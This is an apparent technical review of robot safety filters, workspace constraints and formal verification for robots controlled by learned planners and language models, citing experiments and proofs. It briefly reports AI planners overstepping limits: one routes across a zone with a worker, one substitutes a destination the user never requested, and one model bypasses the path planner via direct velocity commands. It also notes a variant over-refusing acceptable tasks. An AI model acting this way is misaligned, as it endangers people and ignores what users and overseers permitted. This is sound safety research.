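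Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS keeps the hand from touching the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and both ellipsoids completely enclose what they represent. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to failures of these assumptions, and also to parts of the arm that the filter does not cover. One of the failures occurs because their processing discards the farthest 20% of the measured points to remove stray readings, which can cut off part of the obstacle.

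Perception errors explain only part of the remaining collisions. In one of Agarwal's tests, where the hazard moved 300 mm, the filter cut the collision rate from 46% to 22%. Giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion lowered the rate only to 18%. Several gaps in the filter's design may account for the rest, though the test does not separate their effects. The filter does not cover the elbow or upper arm, predicts the motion of the arm's links only approximately, and has no term for the hazard's speed.

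Some of the counted collisions were also minor. Agarwal's benchmark records a collision whenever the hazard moves more than 1 mm from where it should be, even if the robot did not touch it. Counting only episodes with recorded contact lowers the average collision rate across all conditions from 54% to 13%.

The filters also differ in what they do when no command satisfies the rule. Park and colleagues' filter triggers an emergency stop. Agarwal's filter executes the planner's original command and records the event, so it provides no protection when the danger may be greatest. Agarwal therefore presents the lower collision rate as an experimental result, not a guarantee. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter can also fail to prevent a collision if an obstacle moves faster than the map updates or faster than the joints can get out of the way.

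### Safe but stuck

A filter can help a robot complete its task. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target, so preventing collisions raised the average success rate. But in tasks with several stages, the filter lowered success from 54% to 46%.

One cause is deadlock. Suppose the planner keeps proposing to move the arm's hand straight towards a glass, with no sideways motion. The filter slows the hand as it gets closer, until it stops in front of the glass. It then stays there, because staying still is the safe command closest to the planner's. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) identifies this problem in filters for VLAs and adds a preference for commands that lead around the obstacle, while still strictly enforcing the safety rule.

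Chen and colleagues study the same effect mathematically. When a filter modifies the commands of a controller that would otherwise always reach its goal, it can create new points where the robot comes to rest, and some of these attract the robot from nearby states. They removed the attracting points in simulated examples by adjusting the controller and the filter together. When an obstacle sits in the middle of the free space, at least one resting point must remain, but ideally it is unstable, so the slightest disturbance moves the robot away from it.

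VLAs learn from demonstrations, so when a filter pushes the arm away from its usual path, the camera images may no longer resemble the training data, and the VLA's next actions may be useless. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed its task rose from 1.5% to 22% with multi-link coverage.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on a physical arm with an obstacle in its direct path in every trial. Without the filter, π0.5 put a sponge in a basket in 30% of trials and closed a drawer in 45%, but it hit the obstacle every time. The filter eliminated the collisions but cut success to 5% (one trial in 20) in both tasks.

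The team then trained π0.5 on the same number of demonstrations, but with more varied routes to the goal. With the filter on, success rose to 65% for the sponge and 75% for the drawer. Demonstrations of people steering around obstacles raised it further, to 75% and 90%. The arm never collided in these filtered trials.

The filter was still necessary after better training. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, the VLA trained on varied routes avoided collisions in 80% of trials, but in only 50% when the obstacles differed from those in training.

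## Keeping the robot inside a permitted workspace

A collision filter protects a robot only from hazards its sensors detect. Suppose the corridor continues past the dock to a staircase going down. A laser that scans horizontally passes over the drop and measures the wall beyond it, so the filter would let the robot drive over the edge. An engineer can prevent this by marking the top of the stairs on the robot's map as a line the robot may not cross.

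A workspace constraint is a rule about where a robot, or part of it, may be. It can take several forms:

- An **outer boundary** surrounds the area in which the robot must stay, such as one floor of a building.
- A **forbidden zone** is an area the robot must stay out of. Nav2's *Keep Out Zones* gives the example of a courier robot in a warehouse that has to avoid the place where a forklift is unloading pallets.
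- **Joint limits** restrict the angle of each joint in a robot arm.
- A **conditional zone** depends on who or what is present. Temel (2026), in *CT-SAFR*, requires a simulated warehouse robot to keep 1.5 m from an active worker but only 0.8 m from a stationary one.

The laser measures the distance to a wall directly. The robot has to calculate its distance to a line on a map from its estimated position, so any error in that estimate carries over into the distance. The line is easier to handle than a person in one respect, because it doesn't move and the proof needs no assumption about walking speed.

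A zone around a person has both difficulties. The corridor robot needs 2.36 m for passive safety around someone walking at 1.6 m/s, so it has to start reacting when that person is 3.86 m away if it is to stop before they are within 1.5 m.

A zone can also come into force while the robot is inside it, for example when the forklift starts unloading. The proof's starting condition is then false, and a rule that forbids all movement in the zone would trap the robot there. A newer version of Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* describes an option for this case, off by default, that temporarily makes the zone heavily penalized instead of impassable, so that the robot leaves as soon as possible.

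### A permitted destination and a forbidden route

Suppose a cleaner has closed the corridor between 11 and 13 m. The robot is at 2 m, and the learned planner sends it to the dock at 19 m. A check on the destination allows the request because the dock is permitted, but the route along the corridor crosses the closed stretch. The robot should find another route or refuse.

Checking only the waypoints may not be enough either. Waypoints at 10 m and 14 m are both permitted, but the whole closed stretch lies between them, so the check has to cover every segment of the route.

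A workspace limit also has to account for the robot's full width and length. In Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones*, a user draws the forbidden zones on an image aligned with the map, and the path planner routes around them. However, according to an older version of *Keepout Filter Parameters*, some planners first check only the robot's centre. Unless the user adds a border around each zone, the robot's edges may enter a zone even when its centre stays outside.

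Nav2's zones affect only the routes that Nav2 plans. In the ROSClaw experiments, the model could also publish velocities directly on /cmd_vel, bypassing the path planner. It could therefore drive the robot into the closed stretch at permitted speeds. Cardenas and colleagues note that their validator could also enforce forbidden zones. Like the proximity guard, a zone check would have to keep running between the model's tool calls.

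### Eight faults in a simulated search

A planner may have information about a zone and still send a robot through it. Temel describes a language model that identifies a worker in a zone and then immediately plans a fast route across it. Training can reduce such mistakes. In *Collision- and Reachability-Aware Multi-Robot Control with Grounded LLM Planners* (2025), two small models rewarded during training only for valid, successful plans outperformed larger models without that training.

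Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, tested how much enforcement adds when the planner already has the rules. In their simulation, a drone searches for a victim, and a TurtleBot3 then drives to the position the drone reports. The planner, GPT-5.4 mini, chooses from a fixed list of skills. The x and y coordinates of each destination must be between −6 and 10 m.

Two versions of the system gave the planner the same prompt, which contained the rules. One version also had an ordinary program with fixed rules that checked each step before sending it to a robot. The researchers ran 20 scenarios and built a fault into eight of them. Four faults made a robot unavailable, two involved a destination outside the square, and two left the victim's position missing or corrupted.

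When the rules were only in the prompt, the system dispatched all eight violating steps, and six of them set a robot in motion. A rover sent to a destination outside the square kept driving towards it until the 300-second time limit. The other two steps caused no motion only because the navigation software rejected their malformed goals. The enforcing program refused all eight steps and blocked none of the 12 normal missions.

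With only eight faults tested, the 95% confidence interval for the share blocked runs from 68% to 100%. The program's rules are fixed, so it should block the same faults every time. The main uncertainty is whether it would block other faults, and only two of these eight concerned a boundary.

The team also tested the system with simulated interfaces to a humanoid and a four-legged robot. They ran identical plans with and without enforcement, so differences between plans could not explain the result. The system wrongly dispatched 9 of 35 steps without enforcement and none with it.

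These results are good evidence for enforcing rules outside the language model, but they don't show that the rover's whole path stays inside the permitted area. The program checks the destination's coordinates, and the navigation software then drives the rover there. A straight line between two points in a square stays inside the square, but a detour around an obstacle near the edge might cross the boundary. Liu and colleagues state that their program guarantees only what it checks and leaves navigation failures to other mechanisms.

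A planner can also choose a permitted destination that the user did not request. When a user asked for a cube to go to a rooftop helipad, which was not on the list of permitted locations, the planner substituted a drop-off point that was on the list. A check against the list alone would have allowed this. The enforcing program rejected the substitution because it also compares each destination with the user's request.

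### Stopping before the line

A robot can also cross a boundary by overshooting a destination just short of the boundary. *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test of robots controlled by language models, reports that a model moved its robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and that the robot drove off the edge because of poor motion control.

Even a successful trip ends some distance from its goal. Liu and colleagues' rover stopped an average of 0.465 m away, and a scripted program with no language model averaged a similar 0.494 m. With errors of that size, a robot sent to a point 0.3 m inside a boundary could end up outside it.

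The software therefore has to enforce a line some distance inside the real boundary. Let L be the position of the boundary along the corridor, and let p be the estimated position of the robot's front, which may be wrong by up to e. In the worst case, the front is really at p + e. The robot may travel another εv before the next decision and v²/2b while braking, as in the earlier derivation for a wall. It stays behind the boundary if:

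p + e + εv + v²/2b ≤ L

The inner margin is the sum of the last three terms on the left. Suppose the stairs begin at 20 m and the position estimate is accurate to 0.15 m. At 1.0 m/s, the margin is:

0.15 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.75 m

The robot may therefore travel at full speed only until its estimated position reaches 19.25 m. A barrier filter can enforce this condition in the same way that it enforces a minimum distance from a wall.

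Driving slowly reduces the margin, but never below the position error. At 0.2 m/s, the margin is 0.19 m. If the dock required the robot's front to be within 0.15 m of the stairs, no speed would guarantee that the robot stayed behind the edge.

The guarantee also holds only if e is a true upper limit. Suppose the robot estimates its position only by counting wheel rotations, and its software uses the wrong wheel radius from the earlier example, so the robot travels 10% further than it estimates. It reaches the stairs when its estimated position is about 18.2 m, more than a metre before the software would start to brake.

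### Elbows and carried objects

The position of a fixed arm is easier to measure, because sensors give the angle of each joint, and those angles and the arm's dimensions determine where every part is. Joint limits are also simple to enforce. For a joint at angle q, the functions q − q_min and q_max − q must both stay at or above zero, and a barrier filter can include these conditions with almost no extra computation. But joint limits alone do not keep the arm within its workspace, because a combination of allowed joint angles can still put the hand through a tabletop.

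A limit on the hand's position does not ensure that the rest of the arm stays inside the permitted area. For example, when an arm with two 0.5 m links in a horizontal plane has its hand 0.6 m straight ahead of the base, its elbow is 0.3 m ahead and 0.4 m to one side. If the permitted area extends only 0.3 m to that side, the elbow is 0.1 m outside it even though the hand is well inside. An arm with seven joints can often swing its elbow while its hand stays still, so a check on the hand might not detect any movement.

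*Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses separate constraints to keep the robot's hand in a box and to keep its whole body in a box. For the whole-body constraint, it represents the arm as a set of spheres.

Another approach is to check points on the arm's surface, but the surface between the points could still cross the boundary. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by choosing points so that every part of the surface is within a distance s of at least one of them, then shrinking the permitted space by s on all sides.

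Every place on the arm's surface is less than s from some checked point, and every checked point is at least s from the real boundary, so the arm's whole surface must be inside the boundary. The team used the method to avoid obstacles, but the argument also holds for a boundary that exists only on a map.

A larger s means fewer points and less computation, but also a larger margin. Covering a seven-joint arm took 30 points with s = 0.1 m and 121 with s = 0.05 m. When s was 0.2 m or more, the remaining space was so tight that the filter sometimes found no permitted command.

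In hardware tests, people steered a second arm, with a ball attached, into the first arm's space, and all the checked points stayed in the safe region. The filter calculated the second arm's position from its joint sensors, so the tests did not include camera errors. The proof assumes that the joints follow the filtered speeds accurately.

A carried object extends the arm, so the workspace check has to include it. If the hand stops 0.1 m inside a boundary while holding a 0.4 m rod that points outwards, much of the rod is outside. The software needs the object's size and its position and orientation in the hand, and it has to update these whenever the arm picks something up or puts it down.

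### Rules that depend on meaning

Suppose a robot arm is clearing a table and must not leave a glass near the edge. Part of this rule is geometric. Once the software has located the glass and the edge, it can keep the gripper closed while any part of the glass is within 10 cm of the edge, plus a margin for measurement error. But the rule also depends on what the object is, because the arm is allowed to leave a sponge in the same place. If the software mistakes the glass for a sponge, it will not apply the rule.

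*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) explains that such rules are hard to express as a set of unsafe states because it is difficult to define a state that includes everything relevant, such as a person's peanut allergy, and because nobody can list all the rules in advance.

Existing systems differ in where their constraints come from. *From Words to Safety* (2025) converts people's instructions into constraints that a navigation filter enforces. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) infers the constraints from camera images, so users don't have to specify them.

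Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify which rules apply to the object a robot arm is holding (*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*). For a cup of water, the rules might be to stay out of the space above a laptop, keep the cup upright and approach the laptop more slowly. The software turns the space above the laptop into a forbidden zone that extends beyond the top of the arm's workspace, and a barrier filter keeps the hand out of it.

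When people steered the arm by remote control with a cup of water near some books, a filter that checked only for collisions allowed violations in 65% of time steps. With the added rules, there were no violations in any scene. However, the experiment counted only violations of the language model's rules, so a hazard the model had overlooked would not appear in the result.

Brunke and colleagues separately tested the model's rules against a list of more than 50 correct ones. The model proposed 99% of these, but only 60% of all the rules it proposed were correct. Unnecessary rules restrict the arm's movement, and missing rules leave hazards uncontrolled. They had adjusted the prompt until the model was accurate enough on their test data, so the error rate may be higher in new scenes.

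In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the forbidden zone to the carried object as well as the hand. Their software draws a box around the object and checks the box's corners, face centres and middle. The table shows how often a simulated arm completed three tasks without the object entering a hazardous region.

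| Task | Obstacle avoidance only | With hazard rules |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer near a plant | 0% | 80% |
| Moving a cup of coffee next to a laptop | 10% | 60% |
| Moving a raw steak that may drip | 0% | 58% |

The improvement is large, but the arm still failed or broke a rule in many runs. On a physical arm, the full system succeeded safely in all five runs with the cup and four of five with the steak, while obstacle avoidance did so in one of five runs for each task.

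These experiments used GPT-4o, which missed 7.5% of hazards in a preliminary comparison. GPT-6 missed 3.8% with the same tools, and Claude Fable 5.1 missed 10.8%. A barrier filter can enforce every rule it receives, but its proof does not cover rules the model failed to produce.

Some tasks are dangerous whatever route the arm takes, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave to heat it. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' system decides whether to reject a task before planning any movement. It rejected all 96 dangerous requests and none of the 183 acceptable ones. A version that received the written instruction without an image or the structured tools also rejected every dangerous request, but it refused 105 of the acceptable ones. The system's rules describe only where objects may be relative to each other, so they don't cover hazards that grow with time, such as a pan left on a hot stove. The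 team leaves those to future work.

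## Proving that the enforcing software is correct

Speed checks, collision filters and zone checks are programs, so they can have bugs. Suppose a validator is meant to limit a four-legged robot to 1.0 m/s, but it compares the forward and sideways speeds with the limit separately. A command for 0.9 m/s in each direction passes, and the robot walks diagonally at 1.27 m/s.

A proof about the code would expose this mistake, but "the validator is verified" can mean several different things. Take the rule that the corridor robot must brake whenever an obstacle is within 0.6 m, which is just enough for a wall. To conclude that the robot never hits the wall, engineers have to establish five claims:

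1. The code matches its rule. Whenever the measured distance is 0.6 m or less, the program outputs a stop command.
2. The rule is sufficient. A robot that starts braking under this rule stops before the wall.
3. No command avoids the check.
4. The check finishes in time, here within the 0.1 s that the distance calculation allows.
5. The messages arrive. The laser reading reaches the check, and the stop command reaches the wheel controller.

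Each claim needs its own evidence. Program verifiers and proof assistants such as Lean can show that code matches a rule. Showing that the rule is sufficient requires a model of the robot's motion and a prover such as KeYmaera X. Model checkers that include clocks can address timing and delivery. Whether a command can avoid the check depends mostly on how the robot's programs are connected and configured.

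### A verified stop at five centimetres

*Safe-ROS* applies two verification tools to a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate safety system stops it when an obstacle is within 5 cm.

Three programs act in turn to stop the robot. Java code finds the smallest distance in each laser scan and stores the fact "too close" if that distance is below 0.05 m. A small agent, written in a language designed for verification, has a single plan, which is to send a stop signal and store the fact "stopped" when "too close" appears. A Python program between the navigation software and the wheels then replaces every velocity command with zero.

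The team used the model checker AJPF to explore every possible execution of the agent and confirmed that whenever the agent holds the fact "too close", it eventually holds the fact "stopped". The original requirement was to stop immediately, but AJPF cannot express deadlines, so a stop a minute later would also satisfy the property. The agent also stores "stopped" right after sending its signal, so the property can hold while the wheels are still turning.

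The team wrote a 25-line model of the Python program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny proved that the model outputs zero while a stop request is in force and otherwise passes commands through unchanged. The proof covers the model, not the Python code on the robot, and the two may differ. The team describes the Python program as forwarding commands again once no new stop signals arrive, whereas in the Dafny model a stop request stays in force until another message cancels it.

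Neither proof addresses whether 5 cm is enough. If the robot brakes at 1.0 m/s² with no delay, it can stop within 5 cm only from speeds up to about 0.32 m/s. With a delay of 0.1 s, the limit falls to 0.23 m/s.

*Safe-ROS* gives no speeds or braking distances, so readers can't tell how much room the Scout Mini had to stop. The laser's position also matters, because if it sat 10 cm behind the robot's front edge, that edge would touch an obstacle before the reading fell to 5 cm.

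The tests cover some of what the proofs leave out. In a simulated nuclear store, the robot visited three inspection points and returned to its start. The safety system intervened so often that the team changed the navigation settings to keep routes away from obstacles, and it still intervened several times. In a laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. These results are evidence that the real Python code and the messages worked in those conditions, but not that they would work at higher speeds.

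### Proofs about the code that runs

The proofs for Rashid's Lean monitor apply to the code that runs, so it has no such gap. The monitor first rates the risk based on the robot's distance to a person. It then raises the rating if the robot is too fast, the contact force is too high or an emergency signal is on. A proof shows that this second stage never lowers a rating.

A policy lists the permitted responses for each rating. For "danger", it permits a protective stop or an emergency stop, but not merely slowing down. Besides the two theorems described earlier, Rashid proves that the monitor's response is always one the policy permits for that rating. Seven examples illustrate the functions. At the same safe distance, the monitor slows the robot for excessive speed but orders a protective stop for excessive force.

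Whoever installs the monitor supplies four numbers: a warning distance, a stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force. Whether the rule is sufficient depends on these numbers. Like the threshold of ROSClaw's proximity guard, the stopping distance doesn't vary with speed, so it must be long enough for the highest speed the robot will reach. For the corridor robot's passive safety around a walking person, the stopping distance must be 2.36 m.

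If the robot exceeds the maximum speed while at a safe distance, the monitor only slows it down. The installer therefore can't treat the maximum speed as a guaranteed upper limit when calculating the stopping distance, and needs a separate speed limiter near the motors.

Even a proof about running code relies on other software. *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024) presents a way to verify robot control programs as they compile. It lists the compiler, the message passing between the robot's components, the low-level motor control code and the assumptions about the surroundings as things its proofs assume to be correct.

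### Deriving the check from a proof about motion

In the work described so far, someone chose the rule and then verified the code. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead starts with a proof that a model of the whole system is safe and derives the runtime check from it.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a train at position x, moving at speed v, that must not pass a point e. The train's equations also describe the corridor robot approaching the top of the stairs.

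The first step is to write the model. At each decision, the controller may always brake at a rate B. It may accelerate at a rate A only if:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

Here T is the longest time until the next decision. This is the condition given earlier for a robot that may speed up between decisions, written with positions instead of a gap.

Next, engineers prove in KeYmaera X that no sequence of permitted choices takes the train past e. The inductive invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means the train can still stop by e. Like the earlier proofs for ground robots, this one covers a learned planner that keeps to the permitted choices.

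ModelPlex then turns the model into a condition on a single control step, which is met if the model's controller could have issued the given command in the given state. For the train, the condition is met if the command is to brake, or if it is to accelerate and the inequality holds. ModelPlex derives the condition by logical steps that KeYmaera X checks, so nobody has to trust a programmer to translate the model correctly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to self-driving cars, describes the runtime check as finishing the proof by plugging in concrete measurements.

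Finally, a monitor runs the check between the controller and the motors, and replaces commands that fail it with a safe fallback. Suppose the corridor robot can accelerate and brake at 1.0 m/s² and makes decisions every 0.1 s. It is moving at 0.5 m/s, 0.30 m from the line, and the planner proposes accelerating. Accelerating for 0.1 s and then braking to a stop would take 0.235 m, so the monitor allows the command. At the next decision, the robot is moving at 0.6 m/s with 0.245 m left. Accelerating again before braking would take 0.31 m, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes. The robot stops after 0.18 m, 0.065 m before the line.

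This check is sufficient within the model because it comes from the safety proof. A real robot may not match the model, so ModelPlex can also produce a second kind of check. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes controller monitors, which check commands, from model monitors, which compare the actual motion with the model's equations. If the robot above is still moving at 0.55 m/s after 0.1 s of braking, its brakes are only half as strong as the model assumes. A model monitor would detect this too late, because with half the braking rate the robot needs 0.36 m to stop from 0.6 m/s, and it had only 0.245 m.

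The derived condition still runs on a computer, which rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* explains that another tool, VeriPhy, handles this by computing with intervals instead of single rounded values, and that the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant verifies this arithmetic. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), VeriPhy carries the guarantee down to machine code using CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof. A verified checker also re-examines the proof from KeYmaera X.

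### Applying the method to a driving system

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied the approach by hand to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system built on ROS 2. Autoware's steering and speed controller is too complicated to verify directly in KeYmaera X, so Ishii used a simpler model of a vehicle heading for a waypoint, in which the controller may choose any steering curve and acceleration that meet certain conditions.

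The proof shows that the vehicle stays within a narrow band around the curve to the waypoint, and that its speed is in the target range whenever it is close to the waypoint. It does not show that the vehicle avoids collisions.

Ishii then ran Autoware on 163 driving tasks in two simulators and checked the recordings against the model's conditions. The results below allow for position errors of up to 0.2 m and speed errors of up to 0.8 m/s.

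| Stretches of driving | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Met every condition and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met every condition but missed the waypoint | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Broke a condition along the way | 6.8% | 11.5% |
| Did not meet the starting condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The proof applies only to the stretches of driving in the first two rows, and only if the vehicle's motion also fits the model's equations, which the monitor did not check separately. It guarantees nothing for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the driving, and nobody would know which stretches those were without the monitor.

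The zeros in the second row are encouraging, but they are test results rather than proof. The theorem shows that some sequence of permitted choices reaches the waypoint, but it doesn't guarantee that Autoware will choose that sequence. The study also checked only recordings, so it could not have prevented any violations. Ishii considers the check fast enough to run live and leaves enforcement to future work.

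### Checks that improve with measurement

A check derived from a cautious model can make a robot needlessly slow, so Feng and colleagues loosen the check as the robot learns about itself. In one version of their train example, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The check uses the weakest braking consistent with current knowledge, which is B times the lower bound on θ, minus the upper bound on φ.

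Suppose the corridor robot has B = 1.0 m/s², and initially θ is known only to be at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.1 m/s². Its guaranteed braking is then 0.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.83 m to stop from full speed. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.9 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.05 m/s², the guaranteed braking rises to 0.85 m/s² and the maximum stopping distance falls to 0.59 m. One of the required proofs shows that tightening these bounds never changes a state from safe to unsafe under the check.

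Because the measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The software adds up these chances and rejects any new bound that would push the total above a fixed limit, such as one in a million. A learned component may set how much weight each measurement gets, but it has no access to the measured values, because it could otherwise keep the favourable readings and discard the rest. The guarantee is therefore a limit on the probability of failure, which is weaker than a formal safety certificate but doesn't require engineers to know exactly how the brakes perform in advance.

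### Shields generated from a specification

Software can also generate the whole check from a list of rules, a process called synthesis. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. A language model translates each instruction into a gait, a speed level from 0 to 15 and a few other settings. The synthesised program, called a shield, replaces any action that would break a rule. One rule limits the speed level to 3 on slippery ground, and another forbids galloping on steep slopes.

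Synthesis treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings may produce any sequence of sensor readings the specification allows, and the shield must always have a command that keeps every rule. Suppose the corridor robot must be stationary within 1 m of a wall, and its speed can fall by at most 0.1 m/s per decision. A check of only the current step would let the robot reach the 1 m mark at full speed, where no command satisfies both rules. If the specification also describes how the distance changes, a synthesised shield starts slowing the robot about half a metre earlier. If no winning strategy exists, the synthesis software reports that the rules cannot all be enforced.

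Rodríguez and Sánchez call the resulting behaviour "correct-by-construction" with respect to the specification. Cardenas and colleagues also write that ROSClaw's speed limit holds "by construction", but they mean that they designed the validator to reject violations. A programming mistake in the validator could let violations through unnoticed. For a synthesised shield, the phrase refers to the mathematical result that any shield the method produces satisfies the rules for every allowed sequence of readings. Users still have to trust the Python program and solvers that carry out the method.

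In tests with four versions of the robot, the language model without the shield broke the rules 495 times when following a person's commands and 560 times when a second model planned the route. With the shield, there were no violations. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds of each 20-millisecond control cycle.

These counts show that the shield enforced its rules, but they don't show that the rules were good. No proof connects speed level 3 to whether the robot keeps its footing. In another test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", the unshielded robots had between 17 and 36 instability events per version, but Rodríguez and Sánchez report no matching count for the shielded robots. They deliberately left the physics of walking out of the synthesis because a small, finite model could not represent it faithfully.

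### Bypasses, delays and lost messages

The remaining claims concern the software around the check. *ROSMonitoring in Action* describes a tool that redirects requests from ROS 2 programs through a monitor. In one simulation, a mobile robot was carrying a box when it received a request to open its gripper. The monitor blocked the request because the robot was still driving. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box. However, the tool redirects requests only from programs that an engineer has listed, so an unlisted program can still reach the gripper directly. Access control can close that route, but the proof then has to assume that it is configured correctly.

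The monitor also holds each message until it has a verdict. In the simplest test setup, with a checker that approved everything, this added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. Longer actions and real rules take more time. A stopping-distance proof needs a guaranteed upper limit on the delay, which these measurements don't provide.

Model checking can provide such a limit for a model of the software. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes how Dust and colleagues built reusable models of ROS 2 components for the UPPAAL model checker. They checked how long a program takes to respond to a message and whether a message queue can overflow. Two versions of ROS 2's scheduler needed separate models because they handle timers differently, so engineers may have to repeat the analysis after a software update.

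Good design can make message delivery less critical. In *Safe-ROS*, the agent sends a message only when the robot should stop. The system therefore fails open, meaning that the Python program keeps forwarding velocity commands if the agent crashes or its connection fails. The system would fail closed if the agent had to send a regular heartbeat and the robot stopped whenever one was missing. The proof would then have to allow for the time the robot waits before treating a heartbeat as missing.

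| Work | Code matches its rule | Rule is sufficient | No bypass | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe-ROS* | Proved for the agent and for a model of the Python code | Not proved | Assumed | Tested, without a proved deadline |
| Rashid | Proved for the functions that run | Depends on the thresholds | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mitsch and Platzer | Proved, down to machine code with VeriPhy | Proved within the model | Assumed | Assumed limit |
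| Rodríguez and Sánchez | Follows from the synthesis method | Depends on the specification | Assumed | Measured |
| *ROSMonitoring in Action* | Tested | Not covered | Listed programs only | Measured |

### Verifying ROSClaw's invariants

Cardenas and colleagues plan to formally verify ROSClaw's invariants. A proof of the speed limit would have to cover diagonal motion, values that are not numbers, and the path each command takes through the plugin.

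Such a proof would fill a gap in the evidence, because the team's experiments could not detect any forbidden command that the validator allowed.

Writing the invariants precisely enough to prove them would also expose ambiguities. According to the ROSClaw paper, the software logs each attempt before deciding whether to allow it. But each log entry includes the decision and the outcome, which don't exist yet. A formal version would have to specify when the software adds them and what the log contains if the program crashes before then.

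Verifying the check would not extend the speed limit to commands from Nav2's controller or other programs. The verified check would still allow a command for 0.8 m/s towards a person 0.2 m away.

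## Verifying a learned planner, its plans, or a small part of it

A verified check restricts what reaches the motors but does not make the planner more predictable. A proof about the planner itself would be valuable, especially for a robot with no safe fallback for a filter to use. Engineers can try to verify the planner's whole network, check each plan it produces, or verify only a small network that makes the final choice of action.

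### Verifying the whole network

A neural-network verifier takes a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q that describes unacceptable outputs. It then answers this question:

Is there an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true?

If the answer is no, the network behaves acceptably on every input that satisfies P, including all those that nobody tested.

The corridor robot's earlier controller, v = min(1.0, d − 0.5), makes a small example. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive value and output zero otherwise, an operation known as ReLU. Two such units reproduce the controller:

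v = ReLU(d − 0.5) − ReLU(d − 1.5)

The earlier proof requires v ≤ d − 0.5, so P is d ≥ 0.5 and Q is v > d − 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1.5 m, only the first unit is active, and v equals d − 0.5. Beyond 1.5 m, both units are active, and v is 1.0, which is less than d − 0.5. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the proof that the robot never reaches the wall also covers this network.

Training seldom produces such neat numbers. If it had multiplied the second unit by 0.9, tests within 2 m of the wall would show speeds of at most 1.05 m/s, and testers might dismiss the excess as rounding error. A verifier checking the 1.0 m/s limit could return the counterexample d = 6.5 m, where the network outputs 1.5 m/s.

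Each unit is either active or inactive, so two units have four combinations and 64 units have more than 10¹⁹. Verifiers can rule out most combinations without checking each one. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (June 2026) describes all existing verifiers as practical only for relatively small networks, far below the size of a modern foundation model. The network it verifies has two layers of 32 units, or roughly 2,000 parameters, while the small VLA in one of its experiments has about 256 million. The practical limit also depends on the inputs and the rules. Networks with the same two layers took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes to analyse, depending on the task.

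Even with a faster verifier, someone would have to write P for a planner that works from camera images. "The laser reads less than 0.6 m" is a simple inequality, but nobody knows how to write "a person is standing in the doorway" as a condition on millions of pixel values.

### A car controller that passed its tests

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tried to verify two small networks that drive a simulated car in one lane of a highway. In each control cycle, the network brakes, accelerates or does neither. They first proved in KeYmaera X that the car never hits the one ahead, on a trip of any length, if every action meets a condition they derived with ModelPlex. They then used the verifier NCubeV to search for situations in which a crash was still avoidable but the network's action violated the condition.

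For the original network, NCubeV found 14,917 regions of counterexamples in 3.6 hours. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's usual traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead braked hard, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes. Cars in the usual traffic rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

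The team trained a replacement with frequent emergency braking. They gave it only two layers of 16 units because verification time grows exponentially with network size. The replacement completed 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash, but NCubeV still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Simulations started from those regions led to 8,713 crashes behind a hard-braking car.

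These results are compatible because the tests sampled starting situations, while the verifier considered every situation that the model allows.

Neither network passed verification, but software that enforced the proved condition at runtime still made the original one safe. Behind a hard-braking car, that network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs without enforcement and in none with it. Enforcement is easier than verification when a safe fallback exists. The failed verification was still useful because it exposed gaps in the training that ordinary testing had missed.

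### Checking each plan

A language model is far too large for these verifiers, but each plan it writes is a short list of steps. Software can check that list before the robot moves, once someone has expressed the rules in a formal language. A common choice is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

- G p means that p holds now and at every later step.
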